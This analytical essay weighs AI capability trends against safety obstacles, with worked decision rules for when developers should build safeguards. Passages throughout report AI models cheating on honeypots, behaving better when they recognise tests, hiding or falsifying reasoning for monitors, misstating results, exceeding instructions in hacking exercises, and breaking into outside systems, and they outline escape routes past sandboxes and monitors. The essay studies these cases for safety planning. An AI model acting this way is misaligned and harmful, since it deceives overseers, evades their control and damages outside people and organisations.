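Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find similar delays for superintelligence, with 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day wait. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. That model assumes AI already contributes a lot to AI research. If it contributes less, withholding a new model from researchers matters less, and the delays would be even shorter.

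A forecaster couldn't detect delays this small in the data. If every developer had stopped all work for six weeks, time horizons would end up about 23% below the trend line, given METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months. That gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single model.

Safety problems could slow AI progress much more than they have so far. In September OpenAI said that the industry hadn't solved its safety problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. But if one company slows down alone, a rival may just overtake it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone at once. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI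 employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. A binding agreement of that kind could delay progress by years, and nobody could predict such an agreement by extrapolating the trend.

### Is misbehaviour falling?

People who extend the trend to safety can point out that newer models often misbehave less. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's models on honeypots, tasks that offer a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

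Known serious incidents are also rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million records of its models' activity. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found four cases in which a model had broken into real computer systems, all already known to Anthropic, and nothing else as serious.

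Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one of several reasons to think that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in current ones. On this view, alignment resembles the obstacles that chipmakers kept overcoming. Many well-funded people are working on it, they learn something from each generation of models, and AI can do a growing share of the research. Anyone who predicts that this improvement will stop should have to explain why.

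The record is less smooth than the honeypot results suggest. In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), the model matched or beat its predecessor at resisting malicious instructions hidden in text it reads, but it refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026). It did so because it was less certain after the incidents, so the change doesn't show that the models had become worse.

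How often a model misbehaves also depends heavily on what it has a chance to do. Four incidents in 481 million records is about one in 120 million. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 attempts, or about one in five, and affected real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given it a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Most of the 481 million records showed no sign of internet access, so the models had no outside system to break into.

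Even if the rate of serious misbehaviour falls steadily, the number of serious failures may rise. If use grows as fast as demand, about tenfold a year, and the rate falls by a factor of three in the same year, the number of failures still more than triples.

### When a model recognises the test

Fable 5.2's cheating rate may be low partly because the model can recognise honeypots. In one environment where it still cheated often, peralice added a sentence telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour, and its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming test with exploitable flaws, and seemed to lie and exaggerate about as much as Opus 5.5. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

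A simple calculation shows how this could produce a false trend. Suppose a model cheats 30% of the time when it thinks the work is real and 5% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share s of the tests, then

measured cheating rate = s × 5% + (1 − s) × 30%

| Model | Share of tests it recognises | Measured cheating rate | Cheating rate in real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 0% | 30% | 30% |
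| Second generation | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Third generation | 80% | 10% | 30% |

The developer sees cheating fall by two thirds, but customers see no improvement. Anyone who extended the trend in the third column would predict that cheating would soon disappear.

Test awareness seems to be rising. Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that they were treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2 (the same model as Fable 5.2, but with looser safeguards) and in 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from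 almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

However, tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its score substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

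So test scores can mislead in either direction, and developers need to compare them with behaviour in real use. OpenAI has started to track the difference. But monitoring real use is getting harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

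### Problems that appear only beyond a threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky's main objection would stand even if every test were accurate. He argues that some alignment problems can't appear until an AI system is capable enough to defeat the people overseeing it. A weaker system with the same goals cooperates because it would lose if it resisted. Once it could win, those goals lead it to behave differently. Developers then have to use methods they refined on weaker systems to handle the real problem for the first time, and if the methods fail, nobody gets another try.

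This can happen even if abilities improve steadily. A river rising a centimetre an hour does no damage until it reaches the top of the flood wall, so dry streets before then are no evidence of what will happen afterwards. One researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, they "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and many current safety methods will stop working.

Nor does anyone know how capable AI can become before misalignment becomes dangerous. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 km/h doesn't remove the danger, so the driver has to stop. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists sudden changes in abilities or behaviour as a limit of its argument. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz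 agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low. But in Anthropic's biology tests, each model does a little better than the last without crossing the threshold, and he isn't convinced that this method will catch a sudden change in advance.

A record of passed tests is evidence that a model is honest only if a deceptive model would sometimes fail. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is behaving well only until it can successfully act against its developer. If a deceptive model would pass every test, as an honest one would, the chance that this model is deceptive is still 10% after it passes 300 tests. If a deceptive model would fail 1% of tests, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 300, and the developer could lower the 10% to about 0.5%.

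People who expect gradual change think early models will be bad at deception, because it is an ability like any other. These models should misjudge their chances and make clumsy attempts that people can catch and study. For example, Fable 5.2 misstated the numbers in its own code, and peralice found the lies by comparing its claims with the program. There will also be many models between today's and one that could overpower its developers. People can use each of them to study and monitor the next, just as the town in the river example can keep raising its wall. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against badly built ones.

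Developers have learned from smaller failures. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would tighten security for its research environments and increase monitoring of its models' reasoning. AISI no longer routinely allows internet access in its hacking tests. These failures were embarrassing and some harmed outsiders, but people survived them and changed their practices, as the gradual view predicts.

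Even if change is gradual, developers may not have enough time to learn from failures. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company didn't find it until August. At the recent pace METR has measured, time horizons nearly quadruple in seven months, so by the time developers understand a failure, they may be using much more capable models. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher long known for expecting gradual change, now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

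The failures of 2026 are evidence against the strictest version of Yudkowsky's argument, in which dangerous models give no warning, but they don't show that the warnings will continue up to the threshold. If models are caught misbehaving less often from now on, they may have become more honest or better at hiding it, and the rate alone can't show which.

### Does safety require preventing every failure?

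A capability trend can continue past an obstacle if any one route around it works, while safety seems to require controlling every serious danger. This difference matters more as the number of routes and dangers grows. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works, but an 80% chance of preventing each of ten independent dangers gives only an 11% chance of preventing them all. If this comparison is right, the history of chips and solar panels provides little reassurance about alignment.

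It is unclear whether alignment problems will yield to the same trend. Researchers could find a way to align AI by several routes, such as better training or tools for reading a model's internal workings, and one good method might be enough. But that method would then have to work in every situation where a failure would be irreversible, and every developer with a sufficiently powerful model would have to use it. Alignment research may also benefit less from AI than other research does, since no program can check whether a model is truly honest.

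Most failures don't have to be prevented, either. All the publicly known incidents of 2026 were recoverable. To cause a disaster, an AI system would usually have to get several things right in a row, such as escaping its sandbox, avoiding the monitors and keeping people from shutting it down. OpenAI's approach, which it calls "defense in depth", is to contain models during research, monitor them in internal use and add further safeguards at release. If four independent layers each miss one attempt in ten, only one attempt in 10,000 gets past all of them.

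This calculation assumes that the four layers are independent. If there is also a 1% chance that the model has some ability that defeats all four at once, its chance of getting past them is about 1%, a hundred times higher. The trend in processor clock speed had the same weakness, because heat stopped two apparently separate sources of progress. Shared weaknesses are plausible here because developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. The two may have similar training and blind spots.

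The difference between capability and safety matters least when people can recover from failures and safeguards fail independently. More capable models make both conditions less likely to hold, because they can do more damage before anyone reacts and are more likely to defeat several safeguards in the same way.

Safety is also harder to demonstrate than capability, because a single success proves that an AI system can do something, while a single passed test is little evidence that it will never fail. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million attempts, a tester needs about three million independent attempts without a failure, under conditions that match real use. That is impossible for rare, high-stakes situations, so developers have to rely partly on arguments about why a failure won't happen. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring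 documented arguments of this kind before frontier reinforcement learning continues, with the goal of reaching the standard of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases are harder to make rigorous for AI because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

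## How should safety planning use the two kinds of argument?

Developers have to start building safeguards before anyone knows whether a trend will continue, and they should sometimes plan for an outcome other than the most likely one. Homeowners buy fire insurance even though they don't expect a fire this year, because the premium is tiny compared with the value of the house. Similarly, an AI company could think progress will probably slow down and still prepare for the trend to continue.

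### When is it worth preparing?

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this kind of decision. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain it with the fable of the shepherd boy. Suppose six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help the boy, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. If the villagers run, they lose $60 whether or not there is a wolf. If they stay at work and the chance of a wolf is p, they lose p × $600 on average. Running is therefore cheaper when p is above 60/600, or 10%. In general,

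prepare if p > C / L

where C is the cost of preparing and L is the loss that preparing would avoid. The boy should call for help even if he is 85% sure that there is no wolf.

Suppose a dangerous AI capability is eight doublings of the time horizon away, and a company needs 24 months to build safeguards against it. The time horizon could keep doubling every 3.6 months (METR's latest estimate), return to its original doubling time of seven months, or level off before it reaches the dangerous level. The probabilities below are only illustrative.

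| Scenario | Probability | Capability arrives | Latest time to start on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 25% | After 29 months | In 5 months |
| Doubling every 7 months | 45% | After 56 months | In 32 months |
| Levelling off | 30% | Never | Never |

The company can start now or wait a year. If it waits, the safeguards will be ready after 36 months, so in the fast scenario people will have the capability for about seven months without them. Suppose the safeguards cost $200 million and the gap would lead to $5 billion of damage. Then the company should start now if the fast scenario is more than 4% likely. If it is 25% likely, waiting adds $1.25 billion of damage on average and saves at most $200 million.

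So the company should plan on the fast trend, even though it thinks there is a 75% chance the trend won't continue. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Should the company start now? |
|---|---|
| The fast scenario has a 10% chance | Yes, because 10% is still above 4% |
| Levelling off has a 60% chance, and seven-month doubling 15% | Yes, because the fast scenario still has 25% |
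| The damage would be $500 million | No, because the threshold rises to 40% |
| Safeguards take 12 months | No, it can safely wait a year |
| The capability is 13 doublings away | No, it can safely wait a year |

The last row adds five doublings, about the gap Naam found between benchmark results and real work. Trend followers and sceptics argue a lot about whether growth will eventually level off, which matters here only if it changes the chance of the fast scenario. The decision depends much more on how large the damage would be and whether the capability could arrive before the safeguards.

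The company could also wait for better evidence. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends the rule to this choice, which depends on how much is lost by waiting and how much better the next forecast will be. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* uses the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. They had seven years left, so they could wait for further measurements, which settled the question.

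The AI company has five months. In that time the horizon would grow about 2.5-fold in the fast scenario and 1.6-fold in the slow one. The top of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 alone was 12 times the bottom, so the company probably couldn't tell the two scenarios apart before it had to start.

### Why not always plan on the fastest trend?

Somebody can always project faster progress. METR's January estimate for models since 2024 was a doubling every 89 days, which would bring the capability in about 23 months, before the company could finish its safeguards even if it started today. If the possible loss is human extinction, C / L is so close to zero that the rule would justify preparing for almost anything. Planners therefore need some evidence for a scenario before adding it to the table, and they have to include in C the other dangers that the same people could have worked on.

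Safeguards can also use a lot of computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company whose computing power triples every year would add enough to cover that in about two months.

False alarms also do harm, because they make people stop responding to warnings. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that the share of warnings people act on equals the warning threshold. For example, if the boy calls only when a wolf is at least 50% likely, the villagers respond to half of his calls. With the villagers' costs, and every forecast probability equally common, the best threshold rises from 10% to 59%, and average losses fall by about 28%. The British weather service uses a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather. However, losses fall by less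 than 5% if confident forecasts are rare and people have little patience with false alarms.

This argument applies to warnings much more than to a company's own preparations. A company can spend its own money on safeguards because of a 25% forecast, even if nobody else believes it. But if it wants governments to stop every developer, it needs them to take both this warning and the next one seriously. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 redesign of Anthropic's safety policy, expects in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that if Anthropic slowed down alone on ambiguous evidence, people would mostly see it as "crying wolf". Roulston and Smith recommend publishing the probability itself, so that each user can compare it with their own costs.

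Companies that write rules too early can also commit themselves to the wrong ones. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's early policy led it to focus on preventing theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to neglect more mundane kinds of security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. A company that revises its rules often can correct its mistakes, but it can also weaken a rule just before the rule becomes hard to follow.

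### Measures that help under either forecast

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of cost-benefit calculation for AI. They argue that nobody has a useful reference class or a precise model for the risk, so the probabilities are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. The rule works despite some disagreement, since the company in the example should make the same decision at 5% as at 90%. But if one expert says 0.5% and another says 50%, the rule doesn't help the company choose between the two estimates.

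Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to improve resilience by taking steps now that limit the damage from whatever happens later. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they contrast this with "the false comfort of prediction". Their examples include early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and AI tools for people who defend computer systems. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup is better off whether the attacker is a superhuman AI or an amateur hacker.

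Some measures help under one forecast and do harm under another. For example, releasing powerful models for anyone to download keeps a few firms from controlling the technology, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is difficult with open models because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

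The main objection is that resilience may take too long. In his slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". In the worked example, if hospitals took five years to replace old software, they would finish after the dangerous capability arrived, even at the seven-month pace. There is less reason to delay a measure that is useful under every forecast, but it still takes just as long. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar point about cybersecurity, where AI currently gives defenders an advantage that may be brief.

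Narayanan and Kapoor also think the speed of AI progress matters less than most people assume, because AI does harm when people deploy it, rather than when they develop it. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against this, since it happened during OpenAI's internal tests. They could reply that giving an agent a way to reach outside systems is already a kind of deployment, and that better isolation would have prevented the break-in. Even so, a safeguard that applied only at release would have come too late to stop the break-in.

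### Commitments triggered by measured capability

A developer can rely less on forecasts by promising to act when it measures a certain capability. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes a commitment under which, if an AI model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, delaying deployment if necessary. The paper presents this as a way to prepare for future dangers without slowing the technology unnecessarily. Two people can agree to the same commitment even if one expects the capability in 29 months and the other in 56.

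But the trigger has to leave enough time to respond:

doublings between the trigger and the danger = response time / doubling time

The table shows how far below the dangerous level the trigger has to be.

| Time needed to respond | If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 100 times lower | 11 times lower |
| 12 months | 10 times lower | 3.3 times lower |
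| 3 months | 1.8 times lower | 1.3 times lower |

A company that assumes seven-month doubling and sets its trigger at one-eleventh of the dangerous level will get only 12 months' warning if the real doubling time is 3.6 months. So the forecast still matters when the company chooses the trigger. It matters least in the bottom row, where the company has already built most of the safeguards and only has to switch them on.

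An OpenAI model has already met the company's trigger for cybersecurity safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical. Two weeks later, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

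The commitment did make OpenAI strengthen its safeguards. But two weeks is very little warning, and OpenAI was still rewriting the framework at the time. Its models had also broken into Hugging Face before OpenAI had classified any model as Critical, so the threshold was too high to prevent that incident.

Triggers also fail when the tests become too easy. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but these results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to help settle the question, but such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards as a precaution. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

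A commitment that is hard to keep also gives a company a reason to decide that the conditions for acting on it haven't been met. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. People generally took the later levels to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without a pause or something close to one.

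In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause even if other companies did not. Karnofsky argues that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and cites the company's success in making its models harder to trick into helping with weapons. That success is good evidence for achievable targets, but a danger can require safeguards that no company can build in time.

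The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that if people in 2020 had promised to pause when AI showed apparently deceptive behaviour, the trigger would have fired by now. This is a fair warning that people easily get used to each new development. But "apparently deceptive" could also describe a chatbot's behaviour in a harmless experiment, so a trigger that vague would produce many false alarms.

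OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for shared limits on how capable AI can become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company suggests perplexity, a smoother measure, but doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Perplexity could help developers compare their models on one scale, but as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, nobody can tell from a perplexity score what a model will be able to do.

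Legislation has to allow for response time too. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of three proposals in the US Congress. The act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its measures would start after 18 months. At the recent pace, time horizons would double five times in that period, so they would be 32 times longer when the rules took effect. If they doubled every seven months instead, they would be six times longer.

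The SAFE AI Act would also let regulators limit how fast capabilities grow, so they could change the trend instead of predicting it. If safeguards take 24 months and the trigger is set three doublings below the dangerous level, regulators would need to keep the doubling time at eight months or longer. They would still need a reliable way to measure the doubling time.

Another way to handle ambiguous tests is to change what happens by default. Under the safety cases OpenAI has proposed, an unclear result could stop a training run, whereas under a capability trigger the developer may keep training until a test shows danger.

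### How to weigh a trend against an obstacle

The following procedure combines these rules with the evidence from other technologies.

1. Write down the decision, the capability that matters for it, and how far away that capability is. Check whether the trend measures that capability or only something related to it.
2. Decide what kind of obstacle it is. Calculate the date for a hard limit, compare supply with use for a scarce input, look at failed attempts for a missing method, and check budgets and laws for a lack of money or will.
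3. Find out whether the trend has already continued despite the obstacle. If it has, ask what will be different now.
4. Look for a bypass. One is more likely if it already partly works, if buyers still want the product, and if the same limit doesn't affect it too.
5. Ask how much the obstacle would slow the trend, and from when. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests asking sceptics whether they have calculated data-center growth and the speed of algorithmic progress, and where they disagree with existing models. If nobody has a model, start with a 20% to 40% chance that the trend ends within two years.
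6. Give each scenario a probability, including faster growth and obstacles that nobody has listed.
7. Work out the latest time to start in each scenario. Add up the probabilities of the scenarios in which waiting would be too late, and compare the total with C / L.
8. Decide what evidence would change the plan, and check whether it will arrive before the deadline.

The company in the worked example could apply this to the claim that investors will soon stop paying for such fast growth in computing power. The predicted obstacle is a lack of money, so much of the evidence is public, including OpenAI's projected slowdown from about 2028 and the gap between the largest technology companies' spending and their cash flow.

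AI progress has never had to continue without rapidly growing spending, so its record gives little reason to expect that it could. The most promising way around a slowdown in spending, faster research by AI systems, also depends on computing power.

Suppose growth in computing power halves at the start of 2028, and growth in the time horizon halves with it, as in the model by Whitfill et al. The horizon doubles 3.6 times before then, and the remaining 4.4 doublings take 7.2 months each, so the capability arrives after 45 months instead of 29.

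Suppose also that the company's original 25% estimate for the fast scenario ignored this obstacle, and that the company now considers the slowdown 60% likely. The probability of the fast scenario falls to 10%, which is still above the 4% threshold, so the company should start on its safeguards. To justify waiting, it would have to be at least 84% sure of the slowdown. Given the same forecast, an investor who makes money only if fast growth continues, and who needs at least even odds, should not invest.

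The company would do better to start now and spend the $200 million in stages than to wait for signs of a slowdown. To be ready for the fast scenario, it has to start by about the end of April 2027, but it expects the slowdown in 2028, so most of the evidence will come after that deadline. Spending in stages lets it save part of the money if growth slows early.
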